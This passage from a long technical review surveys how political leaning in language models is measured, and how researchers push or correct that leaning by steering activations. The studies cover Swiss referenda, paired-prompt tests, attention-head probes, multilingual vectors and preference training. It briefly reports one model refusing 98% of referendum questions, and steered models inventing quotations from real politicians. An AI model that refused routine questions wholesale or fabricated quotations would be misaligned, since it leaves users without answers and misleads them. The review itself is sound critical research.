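Aldahoul and colleagues checked whether rewording the survey prompt changed the answers. Agreement with the original answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), averaged about 0.7, so a fair number of individual answers could have changed. Some weaker models were sensitive to the order of the options. The base version of Mistral Nemo always chose "Support" when that option came first and "Oppose" when the order was reversed. Llama 3.2 1B was also sensitive to order, so its place among the most liberal models on the congressional votes may be weak evidence of a liberal leaning.

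### A questionnaire and 48 referenda

Barmettler gave models two Swiss tests. One of them, Smartvote, is a questionnaire that helps voters find candidates with similar views. Its 75 questions include whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler scored 66 models' answers to 67 of the questions and compared them with the answers of 184 members of parliament. The models' answers generally agreed most with those of the left and least with those of the right.

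The other test used 48 federal referenda held between 2021 and 2026. Nine leading models read a short official summary of each proposal in German and voted yes or no. The analysis covers eight, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the time. The study compared the models' votes with each party's voting recommendations, and most models sided most with the centre or centre-right. The correlation between a party's position from left to right and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda, and it was higher on the referenda for all eight models.

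Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but reject many concrete changes. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. A habit of voting no can look like a right-wing leaning because there were more progressive proposals (23) than conservative ones (17). If a left-wing party supported all the progressive proposals and opposed all the conservative ones, a model that always voted no would agree with it on 17 of those 40 proposals. On the other 23, the model would agree with a right-wing party that took the opposite positions.

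The contrast between principles and practice is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Smartvote's question about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs already concerns a concrete policy, and the Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, which the short referendum summaries did not. The scoring also differed, since a model that answers "rather yes" on Smartvote when a politician answers "rather no" still gets 75% agreement for that question, while opposite votes on a referendum get none. Barmettler notes that the scoring difference affects the level of agreement more than its direction.

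Another possible cause is that the models remember the outcomes. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 97.9% of the referenda. Barmettler found no significant drop for votes held after a model's release, but had only eight such votes for each of the two models with detailed results. He also argues that remembering outcomes wouldn't explain agreement with particular parties, but it could if centre parties were on the winning side most often.

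The Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions were also concrete, and models still agreed most with the left. Testing models on real decisions therefore doesn't always make them look centrist. The measured leaning also depends on how many proposals would change the status quo, which parties back them and how much information about costs the prompt includes.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

A chatbot can be unfair without stating a position, for instance by writing a strong essay for one side and a weak one for the other. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test for this that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair consists of requests for the same kind of help from opposing perspectives, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are equally helpful and well argued, whether they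 acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. When GPT-5 graded the same replies, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked. A steered model is likely to fail in this way too, so the choice of grader matters.

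OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (unbiased) to 1, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
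- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

The worst-case scores for the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal questions produced the most bias. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but the figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

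Both companies used their own models to grade their own models' answers, and focused mainly on American politics. Another approach is to ask users. In research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, people judged several popular models to be left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral. Such ratings measure how slanted the answers seem to readers, who may disagree about what counts as neutral.

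### Testing a steered model

Each instrument could detect a different effect of a political steering vector, and each leaves something open.

| Instrument | What a change could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test, multiple choice | the model chooses different answers to broad statements | whether its writing changed, or only its tendency to agree |
| Free text on the same propositions | the model argues for different positions | whether it would judge concrete proposals differently |
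| Parliamentary or congressional votes | its decisions now match different parties | whether it changed its politics or its readiness to approve proposals |
| Referenda | its attitude to specific changes in the law | how far it relies on remembered results |
| Paired prompts | it helps one side more, or less, than before | where it stands from left to right |

Paired prompts can miss a successful shift, because a model steered to the right may still write equally good essays for both sides. They can also reveal a side effect that the Political Compass Test would miss, such as weaker arguments for the left.

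A reasonable minimum is to run the following tests on the unsteered and the steered model, with the same prompts and settings:

1. Give the Political Compass Test in several wordings and all four arrangements of the options. Report both coordinates, the answer probabilities and the share of propositions the model agrees with.
2. Ask for free-text answers to the same propositions. Have a judge model classify them as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, without knowing which model wrote them.
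3. Collect votes on concrete proposals from left and right, including some that would keep the law as it is. Report results by issue, along with the overall share of yes votes.
4. Run paired prompts from opposing sides, and check by hand that a sample of the replies do what the prompts asked.
5. Repeat part of the free-text test with a questioner who claims to be progressive and one who claims to be conservative.
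6. Repeat the tests with the vector reversed, and with a non-political vector of the same length.

If the vector shifts only the multiple-choice score, it has changed how the model answers a questionnaire. The evidence for a change in political leaning would be stronger if the model's free text and votes also shifted in the same direction across several issues, and if the non-political vector had a clearly smaller effect.

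## Finding a political direction and pushing along it

Researchers look for a political direction the same way they look for a trait direction, by comparing activations on material whose political leaning they already know. They have used voting records, party membership and statements written for the purpose. A probe can usually predict political leaning from the activations quite accurately, but researchers need to steer the model to test whether the direction affects what it writes.

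### Legislators' votes and attention heads

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used DW-NOMINATE, a standard political science score that places members of Congress between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. They took the scores of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress and prompted three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each one, ending the prompt with "In 2019, [name] said that". For each of a model's 1,024 attention heads, they fitted a linear regression with an L2 penalty to predict the politician's score from the head's activation.

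The first three columns of figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual positions. The last is the correlation between steering strength and the slant of the resulting text.

| Model | Politicians, best head | Politicians, best 32 heads | News outlets, same 32 heads | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.607 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 | 0.396 |
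| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 | 0.381 |

Shuffling the scores among the politicians lowered the best correlation to about 0.15, and non-linear probes did hardly better than linear ones. The prompts contain little except a name, so the probes might only detect the model's estimate of how conservative each politician is. The team also applied the probes to the 400 news outlets without retraining, which partly addresses this concern. The probes for Llama carried over less well to 411 political parties outside the United States, where the overall correlation was 0.531. It was above 0.9 in Australia and New Zealand but negative in some other countries.

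To steer, the team added each head's regression weights θ to its activation x at every generated token:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and a positive α pushes towards the conservative end. They steered the 16 to 96 most predictive heads with α between −30 and 30. The models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, each beginning "Regarding [issue], I believe that", and GPT-4o rated their slant on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 statements, its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of ten people, who included members of both parties and people from neither (an intraclass correlation of 0.91).

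The probes predicted politicians' scores about equally well in all three models, but steering affected Llama much more than the other two. The choice of layer mattered even more. One head in Llama's layer 26 predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.84, almost as high as the best head. Yet steering only the heads in layers 22–32 had no effect on slant (a correlation of −0.02), while steering only those in layers 1–21 did (0.54). A late layer can evidently contain political information that no longer affects the text.

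Steering was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and least reliable for free speech and trust in science. It also worked on two events that happened after Llama's training data ends, a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47. Fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent when α went beyond 30 in either direction.

### A direction from congressional tweets

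Voting scores measure politicians' positions but not how they talk, so Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, labelled by party. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named the correct party for 64.4% of the tweets. Tam then recorded the residual-stream activation at the last token of each tweet and trained a logistic probe at every layer.

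| Layers | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 onwards | 0.92–0.945 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC needs no cutoff between the parties, so it isn't directly comparable with the 64.4%.

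Tam chose to steer at layer 18 because the direction is stable by then and enough layers remain for a change to affect the text. The probe's direction at this layer had an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests the probe on tweets it wasn't trained on. The mean-difference direction had an AUC of only 0.715.

Such a gap can arise when both parties' tweets share a source of variation, as the extraverted and introverted texts did in the earlier toy example. Suppose three Republican tweets have the activations (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4), and three Democratic ones have (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). Along the mean difference, (1, 0), the Republican tweet scores higher in 6 of the 9 pairs with one tweet from each party, so the AUC is 0.67. Along (1, −1), which a probe can learn, every Republican tweet scores 1 and every Democratic one 0, so the AUC is 1.

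The probe is also a single direction, and one direction is enough for these six tweets, so the gap doesn't imply that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, as Tam suggests. It does imply that the activations vary a lot along the mean difference for reasons unrelated to party, such as topic or length, and that the probe has learned to discount this variation. Removing the probe's direction from the activations and training a second probe on what is left would test for further partisan dimensions, but the paper doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't report whether the cross-validation kept each member's tweets in the same fold. If it didn't, the probe may partly be detecting individual authors.

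A better probe doesn't necessarily make a better steering vector. For the Big Five, Blas and colleagues got their strongest results from mean differences. Tam steered only with the probe's direction, so we don't know whether the mean difference would have done worse.

### What changed in the text

Tam pushed the activations by 15–30% of their length on 150 prompts about contested issues and described three kinds of change. Two of these are a reversed stance and a changed register, in which the tone and the type of authority cited differ but the content stays much the same. As an example of a reversed stance, the prompt "Medicare for All would" produced praise for universal coverage under left steering and a description of the policy as a nightmare for taxpayers under right steering. The register changed in the text about Obamacare, which opposed repeal under both directions of steering but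 quoted a Democratic senator in one version and cited medical charities in the other.

The third change is that the model invents quotations from real people. When steered right at the lowest strength, it attributed a specific forecast of tax rises to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, in its answer about Medicare. In other answers, it made up statements by Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci. Tam could find no source for any of these statements. The speakers mostly suited the direction of steering, which makes the inventions more believable than random errors.

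Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable, but supports this only with examples. The paper prints completions for five of the 150 prompts and for five less political ones, and gives no count of how often each change occurred. Only three of the five political examples clearly move in the expected direction. On Obamacare, the answer steered right still opposes repeal. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the answer steered left objects, while the one steered right defends the idea as constitutional. Tam's follow-up paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), acknowledges that steering sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect.

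The examples also lack unsteered answers. A small model asked to finish "Medicare for All would" may write in the style of a news article and invent quotations without any steering. One ablated answer has a made-up newspaper byline, so the model can invent such details without being pushed towards a party. Showing whether steering makes invented quotations more common would require counting them with and without it.

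### Why ablation was uneven

Removing the direction did not always leave neutral text, which suggests that the direction does not contain all of the model's partisanship. After ablation, the completion of "Bernie Sanders represents" was a plain description of the senator. But the answer on Medicare for All contained a conservative warning about government control over treatment, and the one on Obamacare contained a prediction of a public health crisis if the law were repealed.

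Tam offers three explanations: the lean may be spread through the model's weights, it may occupy more than one dimension, or later layers may restore it from information stored elsewhere. A simpler possibility is that ablation removed very little. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam reports that the average Democratic tweet scores −0.086 along the direction and the average Republican tweet 0.080, while 84 test prompts average 0.169. Removing such a small component probably changes an activation much less than a push of 15–30% of the activation's length, so the ablated answers may be close to what the model would have written without ablation.

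### Steering the Political Compass in five languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, also steered attention heads, but used mean differences instead of probe weights. They first gave the Political Compass Test to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the prompt. The larger models in each family were further towards the libertarian left, and English usually produced some of the most libertarian-left answers. Aya Expanse 8B landed in the authoritarian-right quadrant when tested in Turkish.

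The steering experiment covered only Llama 3.1 8B and five of the languages. The team trained a probe on every attention head using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts, then selected the 256 heads, a quarter of the total, whose probes were most accurate. They scaled each selected head's mean-difference direction to length 1, multiplied it by α and by the standard deviation of the activations along it, and added the result to that head's activations. In English, with α = 25, the average position moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings. The same vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

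The vectors also made many answers unusable, mostly in languages other than English. The table gives the average number of refusals and irrelevant answers to the test's 62 propositions at α = 25.

| Language | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
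| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When the model was steered in the liberal direction in Turkish, more than half of its answers were unusable, so its position on the compass is based on less than half of the test. The English and Slovenian results are much better evidence. The experiment used only multiple-choice questions, which can misrepresent what a model would write freely.

### More than one political axis

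A single vector from liberal to conservative mixes economic and social views. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, separate four dimensions instead:

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market |
| Diplomatic | globe | nation |
| Civil | liberty | authority |
| Society | progress | tradition |

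The researchers had GPT-4o write statements about each of 970 news headlines from both poles of a dimension. They then derived vectors for eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in three ways: mean differences, linear probes and principal component analysis. Probes classified held-out statements best, with an average accuracy of 92–96% at each model's best layers. On questions from other sources, the four separate probes stayed accurate, while a single left-right probe became less accurate.

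In Llama 3 8B, the vectors for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model does not distinguish the two ideas until its later layers.

Both figures may be unreliable because they come from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the statements differ most. That direction may have little to do with politics. In four of the eight models, vectors found this way classified statements with only 50–54% accuracy, close to guessing. Two such vectors could have a high cosine at layer 8 because both reflect something like sentence length. Still, the overlap can change from layer to layer, so the relevant cosines are those at the layer being steered.

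Hu and colleagues steered layers 15 to 25 and showed the effects through examples. Asked about inherited wealth, Mistral 7B stressed inequality when steered left and defended inheritance when steered right, though stronger steering made the text less coherent. When they steered it right on the topic of taxing the rich, its middle layers favoured negative words, but the last two layers switched to a word that would begin a refusal to take sides. The main reason to want separate vectors is to steer one dimension without changing the other three, but they didn't measure whether this works.

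### From text to images

In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a direction found in text also applies to images. Some models convert patches of an image into vectors and process them in the same layers as words. Zhang trained probes on politicians' names with Kim and colleagues' method, then applied them to the image patches in Qwen3-VL and averaged the scores over each picture. For 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the average correlated with the member's voting score (r = 0.54). For 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58.

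These correlations are good evidence that the direction tracks something in images, but that may not be ideology. The model may recognise well-known politicians, as the thesis acknowledges. It could also rely on demographic cues such as sex, since most of the women in that Congress were Democrats. Portraits of unfamiliar local politicians, matched for age, sex and ethnicity, would be a stricter test.

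The evidence for steering images is much weaker. Zhang added the text-derived vectors while another model, Janus-Pro, generated pictures, but showed results for only two prompts. "A politician" looked more relaxed when steered left and sterner when steered right. Hillary Clinton appeared in a high-collared Chinese-style suit at one extreme and a black leather jacket at the other. Nobody rated the pictures blind or compared the effects with those of random vectors.

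### Opinion, vocabulary or an imitated speaker

A political vector could change which policies the model favours, which words it uses or whom it imitates, and the data used to build these vectors doesn't rule out any of the three. Kim and colleagues prompt the model for a statement by a named politician, so their direction may represent the kind of person the model is about to imitate. A vector built from tweets may capture wording and layout as well as policy, because the parties' tweets differ in all three. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam found that one feature pointing towards the Republican side responds mainly to numbered lists, citations and formal language, whatever the topic.

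Steering sometimes seems to change a model's vocabulary more than the opinion it expresses. In Kim and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 supported the nuclear energy law whichever way it was steered, citing marginalised communities when steered left and national security when steered right. When steered right on same-sex marriage, it endorsed everyone's freedom to marry whom they choose, then defined marriage as between a man and a woman. When Zhang had models rewrite political statements in neutral terms, steering them left introduced phrases such as "systemic oppression".

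Vocabulary can't easily explain the multilingual results, because the vectors came from English texts and the model was choosing among fixed answers in other languages. But words and opinions are hard to separate completely. In *Framing the Narrative*, changing only the contested terms in a question made open models switch sides in 16.9% of matched comparisons. So a vector that changes a model's first few words could also change the opinion that follows.

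The steered model also seems to imitate a liberal or conservative speaker. When Tam asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. No policy view implies these choices, but they fit stereotypes of liberals and conservatives. Its car recommendations hardly changed. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found that prompting a model to take a liberal or conservative viewpoint changes how it represents common words, and that patterns matching the persona appear in the second half of the layers. A steering vector might produce a similar change without a prompt.

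The three possibilities predict different results on three tests:

| Test | Opinion only | Vocabulary only | Imitated speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between policies described in neutral terms | changes | stays | changes |
| Argue for a position set by the prompt | stays | wording changes | wording changes |
| Answer lifestyle questions linked to party, such as where to live | stays | stays | changes |

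Nobody has run all three tests on the same vector. The existing results cover parts of each test and best fit the idea that the model is imitating a speaker. However, the evidence on lifestyle is little more than a single answer about cities.

Such an experiment would also need random controls and blind raters. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) used both when changing one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B to make a fictional character more distant. On a five-point scale, one judge model's average rating of distance rose from 1.17 to 2.92. Pushing three random neurons equally hard also raised it, to between 1.50 and 1.83, so part of the effect wasn't specific to the chosen neuron. The political steering experiments above report no random controls.

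A further test would combine the vector with an explicit role. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) independently varies the model's assigned persona, the user's identity and the user's opinion, and calculates how much of the variation in stance each explains. The same design could include steering as a fourth factor. If a vector works by selecting a speaker, its effect should shrink when the prompt has already assigned one. In Zhang's simulated votes, models told to answer as a liberal chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump at every steering strength, which fits this prediction. But the role alone may have made that answer so certain that no vector could change it, so a better test would use policy questions on which people in the same role disagree.

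## Reducing a political lean by steering

Correcting a political lean requires a steering direction and a target for how the corrected model should answer. The target could be the centre of a political test, equal treatment of requests from opposing sides, the views of a population, or declining to take a side. Most studies of corrective steering have aimed for the centre of the Political Compass Test, which is easy to measure. They report large reductions in bias, but their measures can't distinguish a balanced model from one that expresses its views more weakly.

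### Four meanings of neutral

Suppose a model must answer yes or no when asked whether the US federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. It outputs "yes" with a probability of 0.9, while 60% of adults in a hypothetical poll favour the increase.

| Target | What the model should do | Probability of yes when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a test | favour neither answer | 0.5 |
| Views of a population | say yes as often as people do | 0.6 |
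| Equal treatment | write equally good essays for and against | any |
| Declining | say that it takes no side, perhaps with arguments from both | none, because it doesn't choose |

If steering shifts the log odds of a yes, lowering its probability to 0.5 takes a shift of −2.2, and lowering it to 0.6 takes −1.8. Matching the population of a state where only 35% are in favour would take −2.8. On a question where the public is further left than the model, the shift would have to go the other way. One left-right vector at a fixed strength therefore can't reproduce a population's views. At best, it could bring a model's average score to the centre of a test.

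Philosophers have faced the same problem with schools and governments. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies three senses of neutrality from the philosopher John Rawls to AI. A neutral procedure doesn't rely on one side's values, a neutral aim doesn't favour a side, and a neutral effect leaves neither side with more supporters. Rawls argued that nobody can achieve all three, and considered neutrality of effect impossible. For example, a balanced list of arguments about the minimum wage may still win over more readers to one side.

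*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion but argues, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees. It proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, and offering the public a range of models. In tests of nine models on 7,314 political queries, refusals scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness. Presenting several views was fairer but risked giving readers too much information.

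Developers face the same choice. Anthropic tests for equal treatment, but acknowledges that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). Anyone who claims that steering has made a model neutral therefore needs to say what they mean by neutral.

### Steering towards the centre of a test

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, tried to reduce the lean of two open models of about 7 billion parameters, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. Their method has four steps:

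1. Turn the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test into pairs of opposing statements, in English, Urdu and Punjabi.
2. Record the model's activations at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and train a logistic probe at each layer to tell the two sides apart. Do this separately for the economic and social axes.
3. Scale each probe's weights to length 1. Use each layer's vector on its own, or average the five into an ensemble that gives more weight to the layers with the better probes.
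4. Add the vector to the last token's activation while the model runs, with α = 1. The ensemble vector goes in at all five layers.

The choice of pairs may have weakened the probes. The team kept only pairs whose sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) had a cosine similarity below 0.15. Opposing statements about the same policy usually have similar embeddings, so this filter probably favoured pairs about different subjects. A probe trained on such pairs could partly learn to tell the subjects apart.

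The correction uses the formula for plain activation addition, so it also pushes a balanced answer just as far as a slanted one, instead of subtracting whatever bias is present. In the Urdu results, the two models started on opposite sides of zero.

| Model | Economic, before → after | Social, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 → 0.0 | 1.23 → 0.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −1.0 → 0.0 | −1.23 → 0.2 |

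Both models moved towards zero, although the method builds each model's vector to point towards the same political side. The team must therefore have added the vectors with opposite signs in the two models, but the paper doesn't explain how they chose the signs. Someone using the method would have to measure a model's lean first and then pick the sign and strength that cancel it.

These scores come from a classifier that rates how strongly each answer agrees with the proposition, on a scale from −10 to 10. The starting leans were small on this scale, and the paper gives no margins of error. A score near zero can also come from incoherent answers, as on the Political Compass Test.

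Nadeem and colleagues measured bias in English with a keyword-based score. The ensemble cut social bias by about 50% but economic bias by less than 5%. Single-layer vectors did the opposite, cutting economic bias by up to 30%, at layer 16, and social bias by less than 5%. Steering strengths above 1 reduced bias less.

The keyword score is a poor measure of political leaning. It counts words from two short lists and computes

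bias = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of words from each side's list. "Regulation" and "intervention" are on the economic left's list, so the sentence "Regulation and government intervention always fail" would count as entirely left-wing. A reply with no listed words scores zero, which counts as perfect neutrality. The reported reduction is the absolute score before steering minus the absolute score after it. A model that went from 1 to −0.5 would therefore show a reduction of 0.5, even though it had switched sides.

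Answer quality stayed high in most conditions, averaging about 0.85–0.9 out of 1 in Urdu and Punjabi, but the ensemble lowered it for Mistral and for economic prompts in Punjabi. The quality score is lower for replies that are very short or long, repeat words or lack grammatical sentences. It doesn't measure whether the reply answers the question.

### One correction for many languages

A vector built from English text may not suit a model's activations in Urdu. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, January 2026) therefore aligns the languages before steering. Its method, Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering (CLAS), rotates each language's activations to match the English ones as closely as possible. The rotation changes where a political direction points but preserves the activations' lengths and the angles between them. CLAS then averages the difference between neutral and biased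 activations over all languages to get one shared vector.

In a toy example with two numbers per activation, the political direction is (1, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Urdu. Adding the English vector to an Urdu activation would not move it along the Urdu direction. Rotating the Urdu activations by 90 degrees aligns the two directions, so one vector works for both languages. The vector has to be rotated back before it is added to an unrotated Urdu activation, but the published formula omits this step.

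CLAS also varies the strength from token to token:

γ = γ_max(1 − u)

Here u is the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 0 (certain) to 1 (all tokens equally likely). With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a strength of zero, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about half the maximum. This is meant to correct confident, slanted answers and leave undecided ones alone. But grammar can also make a model certain of a token, as with "States" after "the United", and the steering would be strong there too. The paper lists the assumed link between confidence and ideology as a limitation. The signs in its formulas also conflict, because the vector points from biased to neutral activations but is then subtracted, which would increase the bias.

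The table shows average scores for six of the 32 languages in the results. According to the paper, negative scores are left-wing or libertarian and positive ones right-wing or authoritarian.

| Language | Before | After | Share of the lean remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 | 31% |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 | 32% |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 | 33% |
| Urdu | 0.59 | 0.22 | 37% |
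| Xhosa | 2.02 | 0.73 | 36% |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 | 34% |

In all 32 languages, the lean kept its sign and shrank to 31–44% of its original size. This is surprising because a shared vector should push answers in every language in the same political direction. Portuguese and Zulu answers lean in opposite directions, so one set should move towards the centre and the other away from it. The lean would shrink in every language if the answers had simply become weaker, for example "agree" instead of "strongly agree". The confidence intervals fit this explanation, since they narrowed by roughly a third to a half with the same 62 propositions. CLAS may therefore have weakened the model's answers without changing their political balance.

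Nadeem and colleagues report that CLAS causes minimal loss of quality, but there is little evidence for this because their quality comparison covers only the two older methods. They also warn that using English as the reference could carry English-language political assumptions into other languages. If a model should reflect the views of the people who speak a language, some differences between its Portuguese and Zulu answers may be correct, and CLAS would remove them.

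### What preference training does to the partisan direction

Developers usually make models politically balanced by training them. In *The Neutral Mask* (June 2026), Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training. Meta had trained the model on example answers and then with DPO. Tam gave both versions 84 prompts and measured their activations along the partisan direction from her work on congressional tweets.

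| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| "The Heritage Foundation promotes" | speaks in the think tank's own voice | calls it conservative and lists its positions |
| "Abortion access in America should be" | calls it a right | summarises arguments for and against |

The scores vary much less after training. They aren't strictly comparable, because Tam derived the direction from the trained model. A high score in the base model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its activation is partisan. The difference in the text is clearer.

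Tam then steered both models along single features from a sparse autoencoder. Steering along a feature for attacks on the Biden administration made the base model call federal diversity programmes a joke, while the trained model described what the programmes are designed to promote. Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but cut its causal link to the output.

That conclusion seems to conflict with Tam's earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror*, where adding the probe's direction did change what the trained model wrote. The findings are compatible if training weakened the direction's effect on the model's output but didn't eliminate it. At the highest strength, the policy features moved the activation along the partisan direction by 1.3 to 1.5 points, whereas the full direction moved it by 12. The smaller shift may not have been enough to change what the trained model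 wrote.

*The Neutral Mask* could have tested this directly, because it included the full direction as a control. But it reports only the change in score, which adding the vector produces automatically. It does not report the text the trained model generates when steered with this vector.

The prompt format may also have differed. In *The Neutral Mask*, the trained model often restates the prompt and answers like a chatbot ("Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform"). In Tam's earlier examples, the same model usually continues the sentence, as a base model would. If the earlier experiment left out the chat format, it may have bypassed much of what the model learned in training, even before steering. Testing both kinds of push in both formats would help distinguish between the two explanations.

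Tam's comparison is also relevant to whether there is a lean to correct. She argues that tests such as the Political Compass find left-leaning models partly because they don't allow a balanced answer. Her 84 prompts let the model present several views, and she judged that it did so every time. A vector tuned to make such a model score as centrist on a forced-choice test could make its free-text answers less balanced.

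### Stances that spread between topics

Further training that corrects a model's lean on one topic can also change its stance on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues studied this in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They fine-tuned each model on right-leaning answers about one of six topics and measured its stance on the other five, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The spread to other topics is the root mean square of the changes in stance on those five.

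To find the cause, they compared left-tuned and right-tuned versions of each model. About 4.4% of the neurons differed strongly whichever topic the models had trained on, and another 0.7% differed only for particular topics. Copying the general neurons' activations from a right-tuned model into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected answers on their own topic.

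The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with the general neurons frozen, so training couldn't change their weights. They call this inhibition, but the neurons still work normally when the model runs. The table shows the spread in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training topic | Normal fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
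| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Freezing the general neurons reduced the average spread by about a third. The paper reports a 20% reduction, apparently because the score fell by about 0.2 points. Freezing random neurons didn't help, so the choice of neurons matters. Selecting about 5% of neurons worked nearly as well as selecting any larger share, but at 25% much of the benefit disappeared.

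A spread of 0.42 is still large on a scale two points wide. The measure may also exaggerate changes in stance, because the prompts asked for a politically leaning answer and the judge model could only label it left or right. Even so, Zhang and colleagues give a good reason to test every topic after a correction, including one made by steering. A general political vector may act much like the general neurons and shift topics that needed no correction.

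### Choosing between steering, a prompt and training

No study has compared the three methods on the same model with the same definition of neutrality, so any recommendation is tentative. A prompt is the sensible first choice because it can describe any of the four targets, including "present both sides" and "don't take a position", which a left-right vector can't represent. It also works without access to the activations.

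Prompts can correct quite strong slants. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt that made the model reason step by step brought summaries slanted by a biased instruction close to the neutral baseline. For jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the researchers had the model repeatedly remove bias from its own summary.

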